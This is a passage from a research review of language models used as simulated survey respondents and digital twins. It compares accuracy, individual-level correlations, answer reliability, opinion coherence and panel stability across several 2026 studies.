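Both profile correlations are 1, because Ana, Ben and the twins all agree most with statement 1 and least with statement 3. But the twins' answers are identical, so you can't tell from them that Ana agrees with statement 1 more strongly than Ben does. A model can get a high profile correlation just by giving every twin higher agreement with the more popular statements.

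Zhang and Ma tested six more models on the Twin-2K-500 questions. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent. Individual-level correlations were mostly under 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Zhang and Ma also calculated profile correlations for tasks with at least three questions, and these were medium to large. Park and colleagues also reported a high correlation for their interview-based twins, but Peng and colleagues say that it is a within-person correlation, so it doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.20.

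The relevance of the data can matter more than its amount. In another test, Zhang and Ma simulated answers to a personality questionnaire. A prompt with only the answers most closely related to personality did nearly as well as one with all the available answers, and sometimes better. A prompt with only demographics produced clearly lower correlations between people.

### Why German household data gave a correlation of 0.59

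*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports correlations up to 0.590 for twins built from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey not designed for making twins. The researchers simulated 500 people with three freely available models. The fullest prompts contained a person's answers to 38 demographic and 728 other questions, and they tested the twins on another 183.

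Kinzinger and Hartmann's best accuracy was 78.8 percent, only a few points above that of Peng and colleagues, but their best correlation was three times as high. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicates and then divided the survey's questions at random between the prompt and the test, so related facts could appear in both. A question about someone's job or home is easier to answer when the prompt contains hundreds of other facts about their work and household.

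Most of the 183 questions concerned circumstances such as migration, housing, employment and income. Only 3.8 percent, or about seven questions, fell under attitudes, values and personality. The 0.590 is therefore good evidence that a model can fill gaps in a record of someone's life, but weak evidence about that person's values.

In this narrower task, the personal data clearly helped. For Qwen 3, the model with the highest correlation, the correlation rose from 0.299 with demographics to 0.590 with all the answers, while accuracy rose from 71.7 to 76.7 percent. Accuracy and correlation could also move in opposite directions. When the prompt contained a written summary of the person's answers, having Qwen 3 reason before answering raised the correlation from 0.489 to 0.582 but lowered accuracy from 75.9 to 74.3 percent.

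### Predicting one person from everyone else's answers

A twin's accuracy is more informative when compared with that of a forecast based on other people's answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a survey of Taiwanese voters. They gave three models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and asked for the answers to 14 others on related subjects. The prompt also stated how the population had divided on those 14.

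Always choosing the most common answer was right 46.6 percent of the time, while the best model, Qwen3.5, was right 52.1 percent. A random forest, a statistical method trained on other respondents, reached 58.3 percent from the same kind of personal data. Ku and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5 achieved roughly 90 percent of the random forest's accuracy, but by the same calculation, always choosing the most common answer achieved 80 percent. Qwen3.5's improvement over choosing the most common answer was a little under half the random forest's.

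Accuracy varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 67 percent on which party would best improve welfare, where knowing a person's party helps a great deal. On whether Taiwan should be independent or unify with China, it was 23 percent, compared with 56 percent for the random forest. The Taiwan question had an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest used the same scale.

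Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė set a stricter test in their survey of Lithuanian employees. Besides the chatbots described earlier, they tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on a scale instead of writing an answer. They scored these probabilities as forecasts of what each employee had said, and again compared them with a single forecast for everyone, based on other employees' answers.

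All 14 models did worse than this comparison. The main reason was that their average probabilities were off, since they ranked employees about as well as a regression on the profile did. But that regression barely improved on the single forecast. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that simulations based on such profiles should aim to resemble the sample as a whole.

### Why better predictions can make a worse sample

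Predicting individuals and reproducing a population require different behavior from a model. If a forecaster has little information about a person, the safest prediction is close to the average. When the correlation between forecasts and answers can't exceed 0.2, the forecasts with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. Such forecasts are the best available guesses about each person, but together they make a far too uniform population. For example, the random forest in Taiwan predicted individuals better than Qwen3.5 did, but its answers had only 72 percent of the human standard deviation, while Qwen3.5's had 84 percent.

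So the lack of variation that Peng and colleagues found is a fault if the twins are meant to simulate a population, but not necessarily if they are meant to predict each person's answers. Correcting it can make the predictions worse. When Zhang and Ma adjusted their twins' personality answers to match the distribution of people's answers, the individual-level correlations consistently fell. Correcting the average answer to each question removed most of the differences in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations.

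*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports a related conflict from changing only a prompt's wording and order. Three models predicted two vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six demographic facts, including political party. Huang and Lee measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large misses most. Writing the profile as a formal survey record with party first raised agreement on trust in federal oversight of vaccine safety in all three models, though one model's increase could have been due to chance.

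The effect of formal prompts on the distribution of answers depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they raised average agreement (kappa) on this question by 0.046 but moved the simulated answers further from the human distribution. The squared error also rose slightly, so the higher kappa did not come from closer predictions. Kappa depends partly on how spread out the predictions are, so it can rise when they become more varied but no more accurate.

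A simulation can sort people reasonably well and still get the population wrong, as the same model did when asked whether vaccines are safe. Its agreement score of 0.32 was close to the 0.34 of a conventional statistical model, but 34 percent of its simulated respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 4 percent of the real ones.

### What validation permits

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using simulated answers in research that differ in how much they rely on the simulation being right.

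The most cautious way to use digital twins is to simulate first and then test the result on people. A researcher might use twins to find confusing questions or to choose which of ten experiments to run. Poor twins would waste effort or lead the researcher to miss a good idea, but the conclusions would still come from human answers. Gallup's plan to test questionnaire items in advance is an example.

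Other researchers first show that a model matches people on some questions, then rely on it for related questions that people haven't answered. Hullman and colleagues consider this unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, because success on the tested questions can't rule out a systematic error on the new ones. The default effect, for example, appeared only in the familiar scenario. They also cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also found effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none.

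The third way, statistical calibration, uses human answers to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form:

estimate = average of all the twins' answers + average of (person's answer − twin's answer)

The second average covers only a smaller group in which both people and their twins have answered. Suppose the twins of a large panel average 3.6 on a five-point question. In a random group of 200 members who answer it themselves, the people average 3.1 and their twins 3.5. The twins are 0.4 too high, so the corrected estimate for the panel is 3.6 minus 0.4, or 3.2.

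This correction removes the twins' average bias, but whether it saves any interviews depends on the individual-level correlation. According to Wang and colleagues, even unlimited twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the square of that correlation. At Peng and colleagues' average of 0.197, the limit is about 4 percent, so 1,000 interviews plus unlimited twins would be as informative as about 1,040 interviews alone. At the 0.590 from the German household data, they would be as informative as about 1,530. The calculation does not use the accuracy score. When Wang and colleagues tried newer models and fuller descriptions of respondents, they saw some improvements, but these did not reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

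Even a researcher who wants only an average therefore has reason to care whether the twins predict how individuals differ. Researchers need human answers to know how far off the twins' average is. Once they have those answers to correct it, twins that don't predict differences between people add almost nothing to the estimate.

A company choosing between two slogans can accept a lower standard. The twins' averages in the 19 studies were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking about ten people. That accuracy could be enough to reject a terrible slogan, but not to choose between two decent ones unless the twins misjudge both by the same amount in the same direction. A company deciding which customers to approach needs a good correlation but can tolerate a wrong average.

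Stating what a particular person values is the most demanding use, because the answer must be right for that person and calibration corrects only the average error. With a correlation of 0.197, making the best possible use of the twin's answer reduces the typical error by about 2 percent compared with guessing the population average for everyone. With a correlation of 0.590, it reduces the error by 19 percent. Even a person's own earlier answers, which had a 0.76 correlation with their later ones in Park and colleagues' retest, would reduce it by only 35 percent.

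## Whether a simulated respondent's answers fit together and repeat

A simulation might answer the way people in general do even if it predicts no particular person well. People's opinions on different subjects are only loosely connected, so someone's view on taxes is a poor guide to their view on veterans' health care. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that mainly the minority who follow politics closely have a consistent ideology, while most people form opinions issue by issue. People also mostly give the same answer when an interviewer repeats a question.

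In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min tested whether simulated respondents' answers fit together and repeat. They used three American surveys. In the main one, 622 people answered 14 political questions, and most answered them again ten days later. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey on federal spending. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 answered as the respondents on all three surveys, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so only on the main one. All three models have assistant training.

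### Opinions tied too closely to party

The first prompts listed age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table compares the simulated answers with the human ones, where 1 means identical. The ranges cover the different surveys, and the last column compares two samples of real people.

| Ratio to the human value | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1 Sol | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
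| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.58–2.36 | 2.04–3.23 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.46–3.18 | 3.21–4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |

Simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were thus about 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. A simulated Democrat who favored climate regulation also gave the standard Democratic answer on taxes, banks and veterans' care, as if everyone followed politics as closely as Converse's minority. This is the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found in Europe, with party accounting for most of it.

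The newest commercial model differed most from human respondents on every measure. It answered all of a respondent's questions in one reply, which may have encouraged consistency, whereas Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately. Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views lowered the correlation between unrelated issues by at most about 15 percent and made simulated members of the same party even more alike.

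### How random answers pass for human variety

Backstories appear to do better, at least with Qwen. Before accepting that result, Bang and colleagues asked how often the same simulated respondent would repeat an answer. They calculated reliability as a share of variance:

reliability = variance between respondents ÷ (variance between respondents + variance within a respondent)

The variance between respondents is how much their average answers differ, with each average taken over many repetitions. The variance within a respondent is how much one respondent's answer changes from one repetition to the next. If the two are equal, reliability is 0.5, and half of the variation in a single round of answers is chance. Qwen and Gemma assign a probability to every answer option, so the researchers could calculate both variances without repeating the question. They divided the reliability by the correlation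 between people's first and second answers, so a score of 1 means that simulated respondents repeat their answers as consistently as people do.

Random answers make a simulated population look less ideological. When the random parts of two answers are unrelated:

observed correlation = correlation between stable positions × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B)

Suppose simulated respondents' stable positions on taxes and veterans' care correlate at 0.6, while people's answers correlate at 0.3. If half of the variation in each simulated answer is random, the simulated answers will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. This matches the human figure, even though the correlation between the simulated respondents' underlying positions is twice as high.

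The researchers tested two kinds of invented backstory. For the first, the model wrote a life story of about 120 words, with no political content, to fit each respondent's profile, and the prompt contained both the story and the profile. The second was a version of Anthology, in which the prompt contained only the matched story. The table shows results for the main survey, after the researchers adjusted the answers so that each party's totals matched the human ones.

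| Prompt | Qwen: reliability | Qwen: correlation between unrelated issues | Qwen: correlation error | Gemma: reliability | Gemma: correlation between unrelated issues | Gemma: correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 2.03 | 2.64 |
| Profile, with more random answers | 0.34 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Life story written to fit the profile | 0.43 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
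| Anthology story | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.10 |

With Qwen, the written-to-order life stories bring the correlation between unrelated issues almost exactly to the human level. But making the plain profile's answers more random reduces the correlation error almost as much, to 1.48 compared with 1.46 for the life stories. People's two rounds of answers correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.75, so a reliability of 0.43 on this scale means that about 70 percent of the variation in the life-story answers was chance. In a simulated panel, that chance variation would look like changes of opinion.

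Gemma has the opposite problem. Its life-story respondents repeat their answers as consistently as people do, but their opinions on unrelated issues are almost twice as correlated as people's. Compared with the profile alone, the story changed very little about how Gemma answered and barely lowered this correlation.

With both models, Anthology stories produced unstable answers, and the opinions were less connected to one another than real people's are. The adjustment to party totals may explain much of this. When a model gives similar answers for every story, the adjustment adds the missing variety at random. On the federal spending survey with Gemma, Anthology's reliability was 0.22, close to the 0.21 of a sampler that drew answers from each party's totals without a language model.

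Without the adjustment, every kind of prompt could reach human reliability, and Anthology had a much lower correlation error than the other backstories or the profile. This is also a hard test of Moon and colleagues' method, which uses base models, because no base model was available for Qwen or Gemma. The assistant models used instead described themselves as AIs when asked to talk about themselves, so the researchers had to ask them to speak as a randomly chosen American adult.

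### What happens when answers have to be consistent

An obvious remedy is to remove the randomness. Bang and colleagues did this by raising each option's probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1/τ), with τ below 1

If a respondent would choose three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, setting τ to 0.15 changes these to about 97, 3 and 0.2 percent. The chance of giving the same answer twice rises from 38 to about 93 percent.

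Removing the randomness made Qwen's life-story respondents as reliable as people, at 0.99, but it undid the improvement in how their opinions fit together. The correlation between unrelated issues rose from 1.02 to 1.65 times the human level, and the correlation error rose from 1.46 to 2.29. Most respondents now gave their party's usual answer.

The life story still helped when the researchers made the plain profile's answers similarly consistent. The plain profile then had an error of 2.54, and the life story closed about a sixth of the gap between that and the human floor of 1.10. In the same comparison with Gemma, the error fell from 2.71 to 2.63. A short invented life therefore gives a model a little stable individuality, but much less than the first comparison with Qwen suggested.

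### Adding fixed disagreements with the party

People who share a party disagree with one another, and keep disagreeing in the same way when asked again. Bang and colleagues therefore wrote stable disagreements into the prompt. Their method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, starts from the ordinary profile and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a level of political engagement at random: high for 25 percent of respondents, middling for 35 percent and low for 40 percent. The prompt describes the level in a sentence or two.
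2. Draw the importance of six broad values, such as tradition, security and personal achievement. Each is "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important, with equal chances.
3. For each subject in the survey, draw how far the respondent departs from people with the same politics. Highly engaged respondents never depart. Those with middling engagement agree with their side on 48 percent of subjects, and those with low engagement on 19 percent.
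4. Get the model's answer probabilities and sharpen them with the formula above, so that respondents mostly repeat themselves.
5. Adjust the answers to match published totals, overall or within each party, while keeping respondents in roughly the same order.

One resulting prompt describes a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks, and noticeably more conservative on taxes, than most people who share his politics. The computer keeps these draws for every question, so he is still more conservative on taxes when the question is repeated.

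With Qwen on the main survey, these respondents reached 0.95 of human reliability with a correlation error of 1.68. The fairest comparison holds every method's reliability at 0.9 of the human level. In that comparison, the method's error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative, and it had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open model. Its lead on the federal spending survey with Gemma was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma's respondents were also more repetitive than people, at 1.24 times the human level.

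The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol. After the researchers matched the answers to party totals, simply telling the model that people hold mixed views gave a lower error (1.91) than the full method (2.22). GPT-6.1 Sol applied each stated departure to every question on the same subject, so a respondent described as more conservative on climate was more conservative on all the climate questions.

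To check whether a longer prompt helps regardless of its content, the researchers ran a placebo test that replaced the engagement, values and disagreements with hobbies and daily routines in the same format. With Qwen, the correlation error was 2.10, compared with 1.68 for the full method and 2.46 for the profile alone with the same sharpening. With Gemma, it was 2.51, compared with 1.84 and 2.71. The hobbies and routines reduced the error slightly, though part of the reduction may come from slightly less reliable answers. Opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 to 1.9 times as correlated as people's.

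This result is relevant to invented life stories because they add the same kind of detail to a profile, such as hobbies and routines. In this test, including those details did little to separate a simulated person's opinions from their party's. However, the placebo was a list of attributes and the model was an assistant, so a base model continuing a long narrative might respond differently.

The stated disagreements mattered most. Leaving them out raised the error to 1.85 with Qwen and 2.36 with Gemma, while leaving out the values raised it slightly with Qwen and lowered it slightly with Gemma. The models also didn't extend the disagreements to subjects the prompt left out. When the prompt covered only three of the five subjects, Qwen's answers on the other two were about as closely tied to the rest as with a plain profile (1.53 times the human level, compared with 1.55 for the plain profile).

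Simulated respondents also reacted too strongly to what they had just read. In the federal spending survey, some people first read a news item arguing for spending in one area, and their support for that spending moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. With the profile prompt, support among Qwen's simulated respondents moved by 0.64. Fixed predispositions reduced this to 0.39, still almost four times the human effect.

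The opinions that the method produces don't belong to any real person. The Democrat dislikes taxes because of a random draw, and Bang and colleagues aim only to reproduce whole samples. Coherent, repeatable answers therefore can't show whose opinions they express.

### Training on personality scores

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, tried to make answers fit together through training. They worked with personality questionnaires, where researchers have long known which answers tend to go together. For example, people who enjoy parties also tend to start conversations. Psychologists summarize such patterns in five broad traits.

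The researchers calculated five trait scores for each of 15,775 people from their questionnaire answers. They then trained a small add-on to a language model that takes the five scores as input and steers the model toward the answers people with those scores gave. To create a new respondent, they drew five scores at random from the distribution of human scores and had the model answer.

The measure of success was Tucker's congruence, which compares how questions group together in two sets of answers. It is 1 when the groupings are identical, and researchers usually call 0.85 fair similarity. Two halves of the human sample scored 0.988. On questions left out of the training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 0.85 with the add-on, 0.46 to 0.50 when the prompt described the same five trait scores in numbers or words, and 0.28 with no trait information. On a different personality questionnaire, it scored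 about 0.80 with the add-on and 0.61 to 0.63 with the scores described in the prompt.

This is good evidence that a description can contain the right information and the model can still fail to use it in the way needed to match people's answers. But Qwen2.5-1.5B is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might follow a written description better.

Some of the success was also built in, because the trait scores came from the full questionnaire, including the questions used for testing, and the random draws already contained the human correlations between traits. Milano and Marocco therefore tested links they had not supplied, such as the one between conscientiousness and grit. The pattern of correlations matched published findings at 0.87 on average. But a crude rule that links every desirable outcome to every desirable trait scored 0.82, so much of the match could reflect a general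 tendency to associate good things with each other.

Their simulated respondents answered by random draw from the model's probabilities, because always taking the most likely answer would make each answer an exact function of the five scores. Real people's answers also vary in ways the scores don't determine, since someone can be outgoing in general and still hate parties. Random draws restore this kind of variation, but a person who hates parties will probably still hate them next week, while a simulated respondent may give a different answer.

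### Whether real people have simulated counterparts

Correlations describe questions two at a time, so a simulated sample could reproduce them and still contain no respondent whose full set of answers resembles a real person's. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) proposed a measure that compares complete sets of answers. It defines the distance between two respondents as the average difference between their answers to 100 questions, with each question scored from 0 to 1.

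For every real person, the researchers find the nearest simulated respondent and record the distance. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the sample serves the people it covers least well while ignoring a few extreme cases. They then do the same with each person's nearest fellow human. The respondent coverage gap is the ratio:

respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of distances from people to simulated respondents ÷ 95th percentile of distances from people to other people

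If 95 percent of people have another person within a distance of 0.20, but the distance has to be 0.25 for 95 percent to have a simulated respondent that close, the gap is 0.25 divided by 0.20, or 1.25. A second sample of real people scored about 1, as expected.

The researchers divided American respondents from the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies into groups by up to eight attributes, then had six models generate 100 respondents for each group. Each prompt also included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. They compared the models with two statistical methods. One draws each answer independently, according to how often people in the group chose it. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

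| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| Six language models, after correcting answer frequencies | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent draws from human answer frequencies | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |

Under these main settings, all six models covered real people less well than independent draws did, even though independent draws combine answers regardless of whether one person would give them all.

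The statistical methods have one advantage in this comparison, because they start from the human answer frequencies, which the models have to predict. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' frequencies question by question, all six models did better than independent draws. So the models capture some of the pattern in which answers go together, but without the correction, their errors on single questions outweigh that benefit. Even with it, none came as close to the human data as the copula did.

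The models failed to match real people in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B's respondents stayed close to typical sets of answers, so unusual people had no simulated counterpart. On the election study, Qwen3.5-9B produced respondents whose combinations of answers were unusually far from those of any real person.

Some changes to the settings helped:

- Including all of a respondent's earlier answers lowered the gap for every model on both surveys. Gemma fell from 1.205 to 1.113 on the World Values Survey and Llama from 1.274 to 1.156 on the election study, and both then did better than independent draws.
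- Letting GPT-5.4-nano reason before answering lowered its gap on the election study from 1.390 to as little as 1.253, slightly below the 1.266 for independent draws on the groups used in this test.
- The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also came in slightly below independent draws on the election study, at 1.262 and 1.250, but not on the World Values Survey.

Changing the randomness of the answers had almost no effect. Generating far more respondents narrowed the gap slowly. With 10,000 respondents per group, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had reached 1.003. No setting brought any model's gap below the copula's.

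The gain from including earlier answers is encouraging for Anthology, which already keeps them in the prompt. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test backstories, so it is unknown whether these would bring simulated respondents closer to real ones.

They also found a weakness in comparing correlations using the average answers of demographic groups instead of individuals' answers. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members doesn't change its averages, so a sample of scrambled respondents can get a perfect score. Independent draws scored 0.994 on this measure, compared with 0.995 for real people. The correlation error that Moon and colleagues and Bang and colleagues use does not have this flaw, because they calculate it from individuals' answers.

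### Why repeating an answer does not make it valid

Many models give highly repeatable answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models on the Lithuanian employee survey used in their other paper. For 31 of the models, they ran the same 30 profiles 20 times. Reliability ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and 23 of the 31 matched or exceeded a published human figure of 0.78.

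This seems to contradict the low reliability of Qwen's life-story respondents, but the two papers measured different things. The Lithuanian figure is an average over many-question scales, which usually repeat better than single answers. The audit also didn't adjust the answers to human totals, a step that can add randomness. With every kind of prompt in the American surveys, GPT-6.1 Sol was at least as reliable as people, so the instability is specific to some models and methods.

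High reliability is also not evidence that a model answers as a person. A table with one fixed answer for each combination of age, job and education would be perfectly reliable, but it would give the same answer to everyone with the same profile. Suchecki and Florès argue that a model bases its answers on the profile and not on the person. If so, its answers should repeat very well.

In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the most repeatable models, each with a reliability of 0.93, yet they came last and third from last of the 37 models on the researchers' overall score for similarity to the human answers. Qwen3.5-397B came sixth with a reliability of only 0.60.

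Researchers also use "consistency" for how well answers to the questions on one scale agree, and this can mislead in another way. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined 29 questionnaire scales on personality and risk-taking. Some scales contain only statements that point the same way, such as "I enjoy taking risks", while others mix in opposites such as "I prefer to play it safe". A respondent who agrees with every statement looks consistent on a scale without opposites but contradictory on a mixed one. Across the 29 scales, the models' answers agreed less as the share of opposites rose, with a correlation of −0.95. On scales with few or no opposites, the standard consistency measure, Cronbach's alpha, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a real trait.

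In all 31 models with repeated runs, simulated employees' answers to opposite statements moved in opposite directions, as they should, so the employees were not simply agreeing with everything. But their answers were too coherent. The models often merged related attitudes that people distinguish, such as being diligent at one's own tasks and being helpful to colleagues. By a standard test, 67 percent of the pairs of related scales were too similar to count as separate in the simulated answers, compared with 33 percent in the human ones. A simulated employee's answers also varied less from question to question than a person's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points against 1.19.

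These differences make simulated employees easy to recognize. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple classifier to tell them from real ones, and it scored 0.99 for the median model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the classifier could not tell the output of a Gaussian copula from human answers.

The researchers also tested whether simulated answers support correct conclusions about people. They fitted a regression that predicts employees' performance ratings from their attitudes and engagement, once on real employees and once on each model's simulated employees. They then tested each regression on other real employees. The regression fitted to real employees explained 28 percent of the variation in ratings. The regressions fitted to simulated employees did about as well for four of the 37 models, but for 20 models they did worse than predicting the average rating for everyone.

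## What happens across the waves of a panel

Moon and colleagues tested invented backstories on three Pew surveys that covered different subjects, so the experiment wasn't a test over time. Pew calls these surveys "waves", the name it uses for every survey it sends to its panel. The researchers also matched backstories to respondents separately for each survey, so a panel member who took part in two of them could have been matched to two different backstories.

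An invented person has no later answers to compare with the model's, so researchers can only check whether an invented population changes its answers as much as a real one does, and in the same pattern. With digital twins, they can compare each twin's answers with the real person's later ones.

### How much people's own answers change

Converse found that most people's opinions are unstable as well as only loosely connected. He used a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 who would have done so by guessing. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, Smith (1981) puts the correlation between answers two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5. Over four years it was typically just as high.

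Changes of mind don't explain this well. They should have added up, so that answers changed more over four years than over two. They would probably also have moved the overall split of opinion, which hardly shifted. Converse concluded that some people held fixed opinions and many others had none, and that those without opinions picked an answer more or less at random.

He needed the third interview to reach this conclusion. As Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out, two interviews can't separate a change of attitude from random fluctuation. Three can, if answers are equally reliable in every wave and changes in one interval are unrelated to changes in the next:

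reliability = (correlation of waves 1 and 2 × correlation of waves 2 and 3) ÷ correlation of waves 1 and 3

If all three correlations are 0.6, reliability is 0.6, and people's underlying opinions have not changed relative to one another. If the correlation between waves 1 and 3 is 0.45 and the other two are still 0.6, reliability is 0.8, and the rest of the instability is real change.

A simulated respondent with a fixed prompt and a fixed model always produces the first pattern, because its prompt is the same in every wave and any difference between its answers is chance. Its answers may vary as much as those of Converse's uninterested voters or far less, but the variation can't reflect a change of opinion.

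Other political scientists blamed the questions for the instability. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalyzed Converse's panel and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and answer options. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many questions on the same broad subject to reduce the noise. Suppose noise is the only reason answers to each question correlate at just 0.4 between waves. If the noise is unrelated across questions, the average of ten would correlate at (10 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87. In real data, Ansolabehere and colleagues found that stability rose steadily with the number of questions and could approach that of party identification, one of the steadiest political attitudes.

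More recent evidence mostly suggests that opinions are stable. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* found surprisingly stable opinions in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, among both more and less politically sophisticated people. In the ten-day retest that Bang and colleagues used, answers correlated at 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans, the opposite of what one would expect from Converse's account. Even so, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* describes the debate as long-standing and still central to several fields.

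The dispute affects what a simulation should aim for. If Converse was right, a simulated voter who answers at random about housing policy may be realistic. Achen's view implies that the real voter has a steady position that a single question measures badly, so a good simulation should have one too. Lauderdale and colleagues divide people's stated preferences into a part that follows from ideology, a stable part that is peculiar to the person, and an unstable part. A profile with party and ideology can supply the ideological part, but a life story would have to supply the stable personal part.

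### Changes of mind when no time has passed

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang and colleagues ran a minimal panel in which each simulated respondent answered the same political questions twice from the same prompt. They counted how often the two answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Real people's answers crossed the midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases after ten days. With Qwen, the rate was 14.9 to 18.1 percent for all the ordinary methods, including invented life stories.

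So in a simulated panel of 1,000 people, roughly 150 to 180 would seem to have changed sides on an average question, though no time had passed. These figures probably understate the excess over human noise, since some of the real people may have changed their minds in those ten days.

Random switches in opposite directions largely cancel out, so a chart of average opinion would look steady. The problem would appear only when a researcher looked at who had changed and tried to explain changes that were due to chance.

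Gemma's simulated respondents, by contrast, switched sides less often than people did with every method except Anthology. The researchers' own method, which writes fixed disagreements with the party into the prompt, produced a switching rate of 7.4 percent with Qwen, close to the human rate, and 0.4 percent with Gemma. All of these switches are random, so even a perfect match with the human rate would not make them realistic.

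### Putting the date and the news in the prompt

One way to let a simulated person change is to tell the model what has happened since the last interview. Zhang and Ma tried this with digital twins of people in a panel that ran for 16 waves during the COVID-19 pandemic. They added the date, the state of the pandemic or current events to different versions of the prompt, and in some versions they used a wrong date or made-up events.

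In the tenth wave, none of these changes made much difference to how well the twins matched their people. Accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 with DeepSeek V4-Flash, and between 0.784 and 0.788 with Gemma. Only gpt-oss-120b did worse with past dates and invented events. The models usually recognized the dates and events when the researchers checked, so they had not just missed them. Accuracy doesn't capture every effect, because answers can shift without getting closer to the right ones. Still, if the twins had been using the news as their people did, false news should have made them clearly less accurate.

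### Three waves in the fall of 2026

Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, tested a different approach on survey answers given after the model's training data ended. They surveyed American adults on September 25, October 23 and November 20, 2026. Of the 1,999 people in the first wave, 1,034 answered all five main questions in every wave. The questions, taken from a long-running index of consumer confidence, covered people's own finances, business conditions and whether it was a good time for major purchases. Such expectations probably respond to news faster than values do, so the results apply to values only by analogy.

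The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and used only first-wave information about each person. Their system, ConsumerSim, put no life stories in the prompt. It used each participant's demographics, economic circumstances such as stock ownership, and first-wave answers. It then worked as follows:

1. The model receives two undated summaries of economic news, one from just before the new wave and one from a month earlier, in random order.
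2. For each question, it judges which summary implies a better outlook for this household, and whether the difference is large, small or absent.
3. A rule outside the model decides whether the household's answer moves. The basic probability is 30 percent for a large difference and 2.25 percent for a small one, adjusted for how far similar households agree. Otherwise the answer stays the same.

The persistence of these simulated people therefore comes from the real first-wave answers and the rule. When Lin and colleagues instead had the model rate single months directly, in a test on past data, the typical error of the national index rose from 3.84 to 24.51 points. Real people also tend to keep their answers. Depending on the question, 68 to 85 percent of the participants gave exactly the same answer four weeks later.

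The eight weeks included the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress, and a fall in stock prices. Groups moved apart, and across 14 comparisons between groups, the changes in the gaps that ConsumerSim predicted correlated at 0.93 with the actual changes. Without the three comparisons that involved party, the correlation was 0.77.

However, ConsumerSim overestimated the partisan change, predicting that Democrats would gain 18.3 points on Republicans when they gained 11.2. Bang and colleagues found a similar exaggeration of party effects in simulated opinions. The eight weeks may also have been an unusually easy test, because elections and stock prices affect groups in predictable ways. Over 41 past months, predicted and actual monthly changes in group gaps correlated at only 0.34 on average, partly because of sampling noise in the monthly survey.

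### Who changed

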